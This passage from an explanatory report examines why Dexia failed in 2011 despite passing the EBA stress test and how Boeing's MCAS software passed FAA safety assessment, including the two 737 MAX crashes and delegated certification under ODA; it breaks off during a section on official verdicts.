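Dexia made long-term loans and financed many of them with short-term borrowing. This nearly destroyed it in October 2008, when it needed €260 billion of short-term funding and governments had to inject capital and guarantee its debts. The guaranteed debts peaked at €95 billion in May 2009, according to Dexia (2010). More than a year before the 2011 stress test, the bank agreed with the European Commission to reduce short-term funding, its main weakness, to 23% of its balance sheet by the end of 2010 and to at most 11% by 2014.

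Dexia was meeting those targets. By early 2011 it needed €96 billion of short-term funding, already below the €105 billion planned for the end of that year. But €96 billion was still more than five times its core tier 1 capital, and the bank had to keep persuading lenders to renew the funding.

The first scare, in March, was over Dexia's access to dollars. Dexia had provided $48 billion of credit lines to holders of American municipal bonds and financed them almost entirely through the US Federal Reserve. Members of Congress were questioning whether foreign banks should be able to borrow from the Fed. Dexia sped up its disposal of the credit lines, borrowed dollars from the European Central Bank against euro securities, and survived.

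The rating agencies did more damage. Moody's announced in March that it might downgrade Dexia, and Standard & Poor's put the bank on negative watch in May. Dexia's ratings were still favourable in July, but the threat alone had frightened lenders. Over the summer the bank lost €22 billion of unsecured short-term funding, including $20 billion from American lenders. From August, more than 70% of its short-term borrowing had to be backed by securities that the lender could keep if Dexia didn't repay, and Dexia began to run short of securities to pledge.

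On 21 July, six days after the test results, European leaders agreed that private creditors would voluntarily give up part of what Greece owed them, but did not say how much. Worried investors bought German government bonds, and long-term interest rates fell.

The fall in rates hurt Dexia through its interest-rate swaps. In these swaps, a bank like Dexia typically pays a fixed rate and receives one that moves with the market, which protects a lender with long fixed-rate loans if its own borrowing becomes more expensive. When long-term rates fall, the swap loses value because the bank must keep paying the older, higher fixed rate, and it has to deposit collateral with the other party. For every fall of 0.1 percentage points, Dexia had to deposit another €1.2 billion. By early October it had posted more than €46 billion. The Cour des comptes puts the face value of the swaps at €605 billion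 in September and, in another passage, at more than €1,000 billion in the summer.

Dexia was soon looking for €15 billion to €20 billion in day-to-day funding. On 23 August it turned to the European Central Bank's overnight facility. The French and Belgian central banks arranged for it to get securities it could pledge to other lenders. From late September the French treasury's cash-management agency also gave it unsecured overnight loans of state money, although Dexia was not one of the dealers to which the agency normally made such loans.

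On 3 October Moody's again announced a possible downgrade, and Dexia's shares fell by more than 15%. Between 30 September and 7 October, customers withdrew over €4 billion from its Belgian and Luxembourg banks, about 5% of their deposits. That was small compared with the collateral, but neither government wanted a run on a high-street bank. Belgium's prime minister said the state was considering taking over the Belgian business, and the Luxembourg bank went up for sale. This left the rest of the group in a hopeless position, because the Belgian bank had been passing funds to the French one.

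In Dexia's own crisis scenarios, a downgrade led to a cash shortfall of €90 billion, which was also the maximum size of the October guarantee. The governments first gave a temporary guarantee of €45 billion, and in December 2012 the Commission approved a permanent one of €85 billion for what was left of the group, which was to wind down. Dexia's French arm also had €18.7 billion of emergency loans from the Banque de France at the end of 2011.

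### Why the capital ratio barely moved

None of these withdrawals was an accounting loss. When Dexia repays €22 billion to lenders who won't renew, its cash and its debts fall by the same amount, so its capital stays at €17.0 billion. Cash has a risk weight of zero, so risk-weighted assets stay at €140.8 billion and the ratio stays at 12.1%. Deposit withdrawals have the same effect. Posting €46 billion of collateral replaces cash or securities with a claim on the other party to the swap, which might raise risk-weighted assets slightly. The swap has lost value, but the fixed-rate loans it protects have gained about as much. Those gains bring in no cash until borrowers make their payments, years later.

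A bank with a capital ratio of about 12% can therefore be unable to pay debts due the next day. The shortage of cash affects the ratio only once the bank starts selling assets for less than their value in its accounts.

The EBA did include the cost of funding in the test. In the adverse scenario, Dexia's funding cost rose from 2.07% in 2010 to 4.72% in 2012, and its net interest income fell from €3.2 billion to €2.4 billion. But the test assumed that every lender whose loan fell due would lend again, so the amount of funding never changed. The scenario also had interest rates rising, so even if the calculation had included swap collateral, it would probably have shown Dexia getting some of it back.

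It is harder to say whether Dexia was solvent in July. In the adverse scenario it would have lost €584 million in 2011, and it actually lost €11.6 billion, about 20 times as much. But part of the gap came from disposals that Dexia would not have had to make so quickly if lenders had kept funding it. The sale of the Belgian bank to the state accounted for €4.0 billion of the loss, and the accounts also included the planned disposal of its main French lending subsidiary. The Cour des comptes estimated that a bankruptcy could have forced discounts of up to 50% on financial assets, many of them basically sound. It also doubted that Dexia's business model was still viable, with or without the crisis.

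Dexia's solvency probably depended on whether it could hold its assets for many years, and the EBA's method assumed that it could.

### Who relied on the passes

The evidence that people relied on Dexia's test results is unusually direct. The Cour des comptes concluded that the successive European tests had made the company, the governments and the European Commission more confident that Dexia could cope if the risks worsened. The auditors called this a collective responsibility. Dexia told them that it had been optimistic about government debt in the 2010 test and had concluded from the result that it did not need more capital. The governments adopted Dexia's view without commissioning a study to challenge it, and the Commission judged the 2009 and 2010 results favourably.

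The 2010 pass was poor evidence for such confidence. Dexia's later disclosure shows that the 2010 shock had covered little of its government debt. At the end of 2010, the trading book held €502 million of Dexia's €56.2 billion net government debt, less than 1%. In the 2011 test, price falls in the trading book cost Dexia €4 million. The new provisions for the banking book were much larger, reaching €765 million by the end of 2012, but used up only a small part of Dexia's margin.

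Passing the stress tests was one of several reasons Dexia kept the bonds, and perhaps not the main one. Dexia needed government bonds to pledge to the European Central Bank, and selling them would have turned unrealised losses into realised ones. France's economy minister had also asked French banks not to dump euro-area debt, and Dexia complied. The best opportunity to sell Greek bonds came in the second half of 2009, before the 2010 test.

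It is also unclear how much a different conclusion in 2010 would have helped. Another €5 billion of capital would have brought in €5 billion of cash, against an eventual shortfall of €90 billion. More capital might have reassured lenders and the rating agencies, which could have helped more than the cash itself, but Dexia's high published ratio did not reassure them in 2011. The lenders who withdrew that summer could see the 10.4% result and evidently gave it little weight. So it was mostly the people responsible for the bank who relied on the passes, while those who could lose money overnight looked at its funding.

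### Did conditions change after July?

The European Commission defended the test as soon as Dexia's troubles became public. Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) quotes a spokesperson arguing that government debt markets had deteriorated since July. Michel Barnier, the commissioner responsible for banking, added that the problem was now more about liquidity than solvency.

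Both statements are true. The agreement on Greek debt came after the results, the fall in long-term rates was exceptional, and Dexia's managers had not planned for it either. No examiner can be expected to foresee everything that will happen over the next three months.

On the day it published the results, the European Banking Authority (EBA) warned that a worsening debt crisis could cut banks off from funding. It was "particularly concerned" about short-term wholesale funds, above all those that banks raised abroad and in dollars. Less than half of the banks' existing wholesale and interbank funding would still be in place after 2012. The EBA also said that the indirect effects of government debt, such as a loss of investor confidence, might be more serious than the direct losses. These warnings fairly accurately described what then happened to Dexia, which had passed the test comfortably.

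Much of Dexia's trouble also began before July. The dollar shortage started in March, and the rating warnings came in March and May. From May, as the risk of losing American funding grew, Dexia had to start preparing a "living will", a plan for restructuring the bank in an emergency. The Cour des comptes says that the Belgian authorities, led by the National Bank of Belgium, prepared the eventual break-up in advance. The same central bank confirmed in July that Dexia met the capital benchmark. The supervisors evidently knew more about Dexia's funding than the published test showed, and they had practical reasons not to disclose it, since announcing that a bank may run short of cash can easily start a run.

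Barnier's distinction is also awkward as a defence. If liquidity was the problem, the test had not covered it, and a better scenario for growth or house prices would have changed nothing. The unrealised losses are a partial exception, because a capital test could have counted them but the rules kept them out of the ratio. Andrea Enria, the EBA's chairman, acknowledged this in October when, according to Agence Europe, he told the European Parliament that regulators would have to deal with the accounting category that let banks hold government bonds that were losing value without adding capital.

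### European tests since Dexia

The EBA no longer sets a pass mark. The draft method in its *2027 EU-wide stress test* (2026) defines no minimum ratio for the next exercise, which runs from January to July 2027. Supervisors will use each bank's result as one input when they review its risks and capital. The EBA had also called the 2011 test "not a simple pass/fail test", but it then set a 5% benchmark, and banks announced whether they had met it.

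Dropping the pass mark removes an easy headline and makes it harder for a bank to treat a result as permission to do nothing. It would have helped less with Dexia, which would have ranked near the top by core tier 1 ratio. Banks must now also report a leverage ratio for every year of the scenario. This ratio compares capital with a measure of total exposures, without the usual risk weights, so it would have drawn attention to a bank like Dexia, whose capital was only about 3% of its assets. The method also prescribes credit losses on government debt.

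The 2027 test covers 63 banks that make up about 75% of the EU banking sector, and it includes climate risks for the first time (EBA, 2026). The authority has since released the final method and says it has cut the data it requests from banks by 55% (EBA, 2026). The risks listed in *EU wide stress test 2027*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, include credit, market, operational and climate risk, but not liquidity risk.

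European regulators chose to deal with liquidity mainly through separate rules. The draft law that Barnier was promoting in October 2011 would require banks, from 2015, to hold enough easily sold assets to survive a month of crisis. Such a rule addresses Dexia's problem much more directly than a capital test can. But Dexia's decline lasted from spring to October, so a one-month buffer might have given the authorities an earlier warning and some time, but not saved the bank.

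In the draft method for 2027, banks must assume that they replace any debt that falls due with debt of the same type, currency and original maturity. A bank in Dexia's position would therefore still calculate its result as if the American lenders had renewed their $20 billion.

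## How the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software passed its safety assessment

Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS, the flight-control software, depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. The FAA certified the 737 MAX on that basis on 8 March 2017. Dexia's result had similarly depended on the assumption that its lenders would go on lending.

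Much of the paperwork has since become public. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. They judge Boeing more harshly than the accident investigators do, but they quote the company's internal documents at length.

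### Why the MAX needed MCAS

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. It decided to put larger engines on the 737 because it thought it had no time to design a new aircraft. The 737 sits too low to the ground for the new engines to fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher.

The MAX's new engines and their casings changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. When the MAX's nose was already raised, the engines and casings tended to push it up further. In a steep, fast test turn, pilots pulling back on the control column also felt the resistance slacken, although FAA rules required it to change smoothly. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it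 turned to software.

MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor on the side of the nose showed an angle of attack above a threshold, the software tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. If the sensor reading was still high five seconds after they did so, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and it could repeat this for as long as the reading stayed high. To stop it permanently, pilots had to flip two cutout switches. These disconnected the electric motor, so the crew then had to turn the stabiliser by hand.

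Boeing had already built a more cautious version of the software for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. It used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the column.

### How the severity class sets the design

The FAA requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to be extremely improbable, and less serious failures to be improbable. To show compliance, a manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail and gives each failure a severity class. The table shows the three classes above "minor", the mildest, with the maximum frequencies customary in the industry.

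| Class | Effect of the failure | Maximum frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Less control or redundancy, or more work for the crew | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to be reliable | Once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion flight hours |

A catastrophic failure must also not result from the breakdown of any single part, however rarely that part breaks.

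Suppose that an invented sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 200,000 flight hours. A system that depends on this sensor alone will malfunction equally often. If the malfunction is major, the design passes with room to spare. If it is hazardous, the malfunction happens 50 times too often, and if it is catastrophic, the rule against single failures forbids the design outright. The manufacturer could then add a second sensor and have the software shut down when the two disagree. The chance that both give a false reading in the same hour is:

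1/200,000 × 1/200,000 = 1 in 40 billion

That would satisfy even the catastrophic limit, provided that nothing can affect both sensors at once.

The failure's class depends on how the pilots respond, because a stabiliser that moves by mistake is a nuisance if they correct it and fatal if they don't. With the single sensor in the example, if one crew in 100 failed to recover, the aircraft would crash once in 20 million flight hours, which is 50 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. Whether the design needs a second sensor therefore depends largely on the assumption about pilots.

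### How Boeing arrived at "major"

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", even if the software moved the stabiliser as far as it could. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing based this rating on assumptions about how pilots would respond. It assumed that they would readily notice the movement and could counter it with the column, without unusual skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately use trim to relieve any heavy force on the column, and would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued.

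Boeing used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The weakness was therefore in the FAA's standard as well as in Boeing's assessment of one system.

Boeing tested the assumptions in a simulator. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian findings on the first crash, describes tests in which the stabiliser moved to the limit of MCAS's authority and beyond before the pilots responded. This was a fairly demanding test of whether the aircraft remained controllable, and the pilots could still recover with the column alone.

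Boeing's simulator tests were a much weaker check on whether pilots would understand what was happening, because Boeing moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. A falsely high angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and produces alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB points out that Boeing left all of these warnings out of the tests.

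According to the House committee, FAA guidance presumes that pilots recognise a runaway stabiliser and complete the procedure within four seconds. In a review the committee quotes, an international panel of aviation authorities found no studies to support the guidance on reaction times and noted that pilots in real accidents may take significantly longer. In the first crash, a full MCAS movement lasted about ten seconds, so a pilot who reacted within four would have stopped it before it was half complete.

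Boeing also decided that repeated activations would be no worse than a single one, because it expected pilots to trim the aircraft after each. It recorded this reasoning in an email about a June 2016 meeting, not in the formal certification papers.

Some employees had questioned the safety of MCAS. In December 2015 an engineer who also did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot found the software working against his trim inputs in a slow manoeuvre. When another engineer asked whether this was a safety issue, a colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Another engineer wrote, incorrectly, that the software would shut down immediately if the sensor data were faulty. Participants at a meeting that month concluded that a false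 reading did not require a redesign.

### The increase in authority

In March 2016 Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speeds. On 30 March the programme's managers approved a version of MCAS that could act at those speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, up from 0.6 degrees in the original design.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change in MCAS's power. Slower air pushes less hard on the tail, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. At high speeds, KNKT reports, the limit did not change significantly. Boeing repeated part of its assessment after the increase and left the rest as it was:

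| Item in the assessment | What Boeing did after the increase |
|---|---|
| Full activation at low speed | Pilots flew it in the simulator and rated it minor |
| Full activation at high speed | Kept the earlier major rating |
| A three-second stabiliser movement | Judged a new simulation unnecessary |
| Analysis of single and multiple failures | Had finished it before the change and did not redo it |
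| Description of MCAS failure in the hazard table | Left the old limits in place |
| False reading from one sensor | Had identified it but did not analyse it |
| Loss of one sensor, then a false reading from the other | Did not simulate it, judging it extremely improbable |

The entries on the simulator ratings come from KNKT. The others come from a presentation, quoted by the House committee, that Boeing gave the FAA in December 2018, after the first crash. Boeing concluded that none of the omissions broke FAA rules, and an unfinished FAA review in early 2019 also found no breach.

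The missing failure analysis was probably more important than the missing simulations. It would have required someone to follow a false reading through the aircraft and work out everything the pilots would see and feel, so it was the work most likely to reveal the flaw in assuming that they would cope. But that assumption had led to a rating of only "major", which meant that Boeing did not have to do the analysis. AirInsight, an aviation website, quotes KNKT's conclusion that the rating did not require a more rigorous analysis.

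Boeing says it told the FAA and foreign regulators many times about the wider range of speeds, and that FAA staff watched the new version during flight tests. The House committee accepts that some communications mentioned the change, but Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment. The international panel found that FAA technical staff would not have learned about MCAS's input signals or the limits of its authority from the certification papers. The FAA left final approval of the stabiliser safety analysis to Boeing in December 2016.

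The FAA official who handled the pilots' manual did not know about the redesign. A few hours after the managers approved it, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked this official for permission to remove MCAS from the manual. He wrote that the software operated only far outside normal flight. The official approved the removal. The committee could not establish whether Forkner himself knew about the redesign.

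Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, later said the company wanted to give pilots only useful information. But the committee found 2013 minutes in which employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. Boeing replies that its staff repeatedly mentioned MCAS to regulators by name and called it new. The records support the charge that Boeing played MCAS down, but not the charge that it hid the software from the FAA.

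Knowledge of MCAS was incomplete inside Boeing as well. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign, told the committee he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

Foreign regulators relied partly on the FAA's work. Indonesia sent a four-person team to Boeing for ten days in April 2017, according to KNKT. Boeing discussed MCAS in an introductory briefing. The team identified nine additional requirements, on matters such as bilingual signs and where to put a bomb found on board, but apparently none of them concerned MCAS.

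### The pilot who took more than ten seconds

Boeing had evidence from the start of the programme that a pilot might react too slowly. In autumn 2012 two of its test pilots faced an unwanted stabiliser movement in a simulator during a steep, fast turn. One recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds, with help from another crew member. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches and judged the condition catastrophic because the crew could not stop the aircraft from gaining speed.

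On 1 November 2012 an engineer emailed the pilots to ask how to classify the failure. The engineer wrote that "hazardous" would be adequate if training and knowledge of MCAS made pilots react quickly enough, and asked whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic" if some pilots would not recognise the problem in time.

Boeing chose the rating "hazardous" for this manoeuvre, which lies outside normal flight. Airline pilots hardly ever fly such a turn, so the "major" rating for normal flight presumably mattered more for the design. Six versions of an internal requirements document, issued between 2015 and 2018, gave four seconds as the typical reaction time and noted that a reaction time of more than ten seconds had been catastrophic. Boeing told the House committee that it could find no record of having shared any version with the FAA, though no rule specifically required it to do so.

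Teal said he had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, gave a similar answer when the committee asked whether the agency had known about the test. Both answers overlook what the test showed about how long a trained pilot might take to intervene.

Two pilots in an unusual manoeuvre, one of whom reacted slowly, are far too few to estimate how often airline crews would fail. But the slow reaction was a good reason to test the same failure on many more pilots, preferably ones who had never heard of MCAS. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out relying on a single sensor. The engineer had asked about pilots who knew about MCAS, but Boeing later removed it from the pilots' manual.

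### What happened on three flights

The NTSB compared three flights on which a false sensor reading activated MCAS, two of which crashed. On all three, the angle-of-attack sensor on the captain's side read much higher than the other one, the stick shaker went off, and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS began pushing the nose down when the crew retracted the flaps.

The first was a Lion Air flight from Denpasar to Jakarta on 28 October 2018. The crew countered several activations before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain turned the system off with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

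Another crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning as Lion Air flight 610. They countered the first activation, and MCAS pushed the nose down again about five seconds later. It activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots trimmed against it each time but did not fully counter the last few activations. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

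On 10 March 2019, the captain of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 only partly countered the first MCAS activation. He fully countered the second but did not restore the aircraft's trim. The crew then used the cutout switches, as the procedure required, but still had to pull hard on the column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests someone had turned the system back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived into the ground. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

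None of the three crews immediately carried out the runaway stabiliser procedure, and the NTSB found that none responded as Boeing had assumed. The Lion Air pilots did repeatedly trim against MCAS, so Boeing was partly right about what they would do, but it was wrong to assume that repeated activations were no worse than one. KNKT investigators found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move after two activations if the pilot did nothing to counter them.

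Both fatal flights also got into trouble soon after take-off, at fairly low speeds, where Boeing's pilots had rated a full activation as minor. The NTSB recommended that Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts that could accompany such a failure.

### Maintenance, crew actions and Boeing's defence

MCAS did not cause the Lion Air crash by itself. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors and said the accident might not have happened if any one of them had been absent, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance as issues*.

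Several of the failures that contributed to the Lion Air crash concerned maintenance. *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that the aircraft had shown faulty flight data since 26 October. Engineers in Denpasar replaced an angle-of-attack sensor, but the replacement had a calibration error. Xtra Aerospace, which refurbished the sensor, and the engineers who installed it could both have found the error by testing. An alert that the two sensors disagreed might also have revealed the problem, but it did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display. Boeing had known this since August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

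The crew that landed safely in Jakarta described the problems incompletely in the aircraft's log. The engineers there did not fix the underlying fault, and the next crew took off with the same sensor. The investigators also found that the pilots had made errors (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

These findings explain why the sensor was wrong and why the aircraft flew again, but they are a weak defence of the safety assessment, which was meant to account for failed parts and crews under pressure. Angle-of-attack sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. CNN, cited by the House committee, counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

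Boeing's main defence, as one of its representatives told the American Airlines pilots' union in November 2018, was that it had designed and certified MCAS on the basis that the software and a trained pilot would work together. This is a normal way to design an aircraft, and pilots do handle many failures that would otherwise be fatal. But the union's officials objected that nobody had told pilots that MCAS existed. In October 2019 a Boeing executive, John Hamilton, acknowledged to Congress that pilots had not trimmed against MCAS in the way the company had assumed they would. Boeing promised to put more information in the manuals.

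A panel appointed by the US transport secretary took a more favourable view of the FAA's process. In its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process called the certification system effective and pointed to the excellent safety record of American airlines. The experts it interviewed all thought that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer. That is plausible for MCAS, since Boeing would have used the same assumptions about pilots. But the panel concluded that the FAA should require more study of how a changed part interacts with the rest of the aircraft.

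### The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive to airlines. The directive described the signs of a false angle-of-attack reading and required pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The FAA had deleted a reference to MCAS from its draft. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for more information.

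FAA engineers then estimated the remaining risk. Their analysis, dated 3 December, predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of the MAX fleet if pilots followed the directive but Boeing did not change MCAS. The engineers assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a lifetime of 30 years, and that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly.

The House committee calculates that this meant a fatal crash every two years. But that is an average for a much larger fleet than airlines had at the time. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years and 15 of them crash, there is one crash for every:

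4,800 × 30 ÷ 15 = 9,600 aircraft-years

The FAA expected a software fix by July 2019. Around 400 aircraft flying for eight months would total about 267 aircraft-years, which gives a roughly 3% chance of another crash before the fix. The figure in the FAA's model may have been somewhat higher, because airlines would receive most of the aircraft later and the fleet would fly less overall.

A 3% risk of a crash over a few months may help explain why the FAA did not ground the fleet, but it was very high by certification standards. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the estimate implied a crash about every 29 million flight hours. The customary limit for a catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours.

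The estimate also depended heavily on the assumption about pilots. If half of them failed to respond properly, the expected number of crashes before July would rise from about 0.03 to 1.4. By December the FAA knew of two flights on which MCAS had acted on a false reading, and one of them had crashed. The directive gave later crews better information, so it was reasonable to expect more than half of them to succeed. But expecting 99 out of 100 to succeed was extremely optimistic, and the FAA did not have Boeing's simulator result from 2012.

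The engineers presented the analysis to an FAA review board in Seattle on 11 December. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee that he did not know the details of the analysis but believed staff had used the method correctly. The FAA did not tell the committee which of its senior leaders had known about the estimate.

Dickson, who became administrator after the crashes, defended the decision to keep the fleet flying by telling Congress that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air accident. He later wrote that the agency had known after the accident that a faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down. It had also decided, when it issued the November directive, that the permanent solution was to redesign MCAS.

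The MAX kept its certificate after the first crash, and airlines kept flying it. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more before the second crash, which brought the fleet to 387. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash, and was the last aviation authority to do so.

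## Delegated certification at Boeing, and what has changed since the crashes

The FAA left final approval of the MAX's stabiliser safety analysis to Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the agency. They worked under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), an arrangement that the FAA created in 2005 and Boeing adopted in 2009. After the crashes, official reviewers disagreed about how much ODA had contributed to the failure.

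### Who signs for the FAA

Under an ODA, the FAA authorises a company as a whole and approves the procedures it must follow. The people who act for the FAA form a separate unit inside the company. The head of the unit must have at least five years' experience of working with the FAA on similar projects, but must be a full-time employee of the company, according to the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process.

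Boeing chooses the members of its unit, while the FAA sets minimum qualifications, including eight years of engineering experience, and oversees the appointment process. At the beginning of 2020 the unit had 1,399 members, 1,004 in engineering and 395 in manufacturing. It was slightly larger than the FAA's entire aircraft certification service.

For a new aircraft, the manufacturer and the FAA divide the certification work into plans. Each plan covers part of the design and sets out how the manufacturer will show that that part meets the rules. For each plan, the FAA decides whether its own staff or the manufacturer's unit will judge the evidence, considering how dangerous an unnoticed breach of the rules would be, how novel the feature is, and how far it trusts the manufacturer. If the FAA delegates the plan, a unit member examines the tests and analyses and decides on the FAA's behalf whether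 the design complies. A team of FAA specialists supervises the unit and audits it in detail every two years, and the FAA still issues the type certificate.

Some decisions always stay with the FAA. Unit members may not grant exemptions, approve unproven technology, depart from FAA policy, or accept an alternative to a rule as equally safe. Only the FAA can write special conditions, which are extra rules for a feature that existing regulations do not cover.

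During a large project, the FAA tends to keep a certification plan while its staff get to know the design and agree on how to test it, then hand it over to the company once they are comfortable. According to the agency's internal instructions, FAA involvement adds less value when the agency trusts the people making the finding. This makes sense as long as the design stays the same, but Boeing greatly increased MCAS's authority in March 2016, late in the project.

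The FAA also needs the manufacturer's help to decide which plans to keep. The Special Committee called the information a manufacturer provides at this stage crucial. It noted that no regulation requires the manufacturer to disclose its design assumptions, though the critical ones normally come up during the FAA's review. Boeing gave the FAA a list of 12 significant changes from the previous 737. The new wingtips and the reshaped tail cone each had its own entry, while MCAS was included under "system revisions".

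### How much of the MAX the FAA delegated

The US Transportation Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, examined the MAX's certification in several audits. The first (DOT OIG, 2020) established a timeline, from which the House committee took its figures. The Special Committee made its own count and reached a slightly different total.

| Count | Plans in total | Kept by the FAA | Delegated to Boeing | Share delegated |
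|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general, 2013 | 87 | 59 | 28 | 32% |
| Special Committee, initial decision | 93 | 58 | 35 | 38% |
| Inspector general, November 2016 | 91 | 12 | 79 | 87% |

The inspector general's main audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8*, followed in February 2021. It gives the same final share of 87%, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. It also confirms that the delegated plans included those for the flight controls and stabiliser, which covered MCAS.

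A share of 87% was normal for the industry. FAA data for 2018 show that four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. The percentage counts every plan equally, however dangerous a mistake in it would be. The FAA's decision to delegate the flight controls matters much more than whether it delegated 79 plans or 60.

The Special Committee stressed that the FAA had delegated oversight of the flight controls to Boeing only after several years of reviewing and discussing the design. This is consistent with the inspector general's figures. But it also means the FAA had formed much of its view of the system before the redesign, and then handed the plan to Boeing when a fresh look would have been most useful.

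### Pressure on Boeing's unit members

A company with an ODA must protect its unit members from commercial pressure. It may not give them conflicting duties, and it has to provide ways to report interference, including an anonymous online tool. The law treats the members as independent of their employer when they act for the FAA.

This independence was already in doubt before the FAA certified the MAX. By 2015 the agency was pursuing 13 enforcement investigations against Boeing, and it found that some employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had represented Boeing's interests instead. Boeing paid $12 million in a settlement that took effect in January 2016 and risked having to pay another $24 million if it did not improve. The two most senior people in its ODA had to stop advocating for the company.

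In November 2016, four months before the MAX received its certificate, 39% of Boeing's unit members said in an internal survey that they had experienced undue pressure, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that about a third of those in a 2016 Boeing review were concerned about interference, which may have been a different question. Neither figure shows how many people gave in to the pressure. Members who refused to sign despite pressure would presumably have reported it too, and in those cases the system would have worked.

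One employee whom the FAA interviewed in 2021 described having to explain to a manager a refusal to approve something, and indicated that the company then looked for someone else in the unit who would approve it, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates safety culture at Boeing after complaints from engineers raise concern*. If a company can do that, one person's independence provides little protection. Another employee said that design engineers pushed for approvals all the time. But The Daily Herald's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reports that it was unclear how many people the FAA had interviewed, or how well they represented the hundreds who do this work. Boeing replied that it was continuously improving the processes that protect the unit's independence.

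In its 2021 audit, DOT OIG went further than the surveys and concluded that the structure and processes of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that unit members were independent enough.

FAA staff were also under pressure, so it is less clear that taking work back from Boeing would solve the problem. In a draft survey from February 2020, 56% of respondents in the FAA's certification service thought that outside influence on the agency was excessive and affected safety, and 54% thought the agency did not delegate appropriately. The House committee also found that senior FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in ways that suited Boeing. One dispute was over the MAX's rudder cables and another was over lightning protection on the 787, a larger Boeing jet.

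### What unit members knew and the FAA did not

The House committee found several cases in which unit members did not pass important safety information to the FAA because no rule required them to. They had often tried to raise these problems inside Boeing.

One of them was the engineer who had asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. After a colleague answered, Boeing evidently considered the question settled.

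Boeing also waited until after the Lion Air crash to tell airlines that the alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors was faulty. The FAA later said it had taken no action against the unit members involved because they had followed their approved process. DeFazio and Larsen, the two congressmen who led the House investigation, objected in a letter to the inspector general that this inaction could encourage manufacturers to ignore the designs the FAA had approved. If the FAA was right about the rules, the approved process allowed people acting on the agency's behalf to keep a known defect from it.

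### Two official verdicts

The House committee's majority blamed the crashes partly on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It described the agency as captured by Boeing, and found that excessive delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight and made the public less safe.

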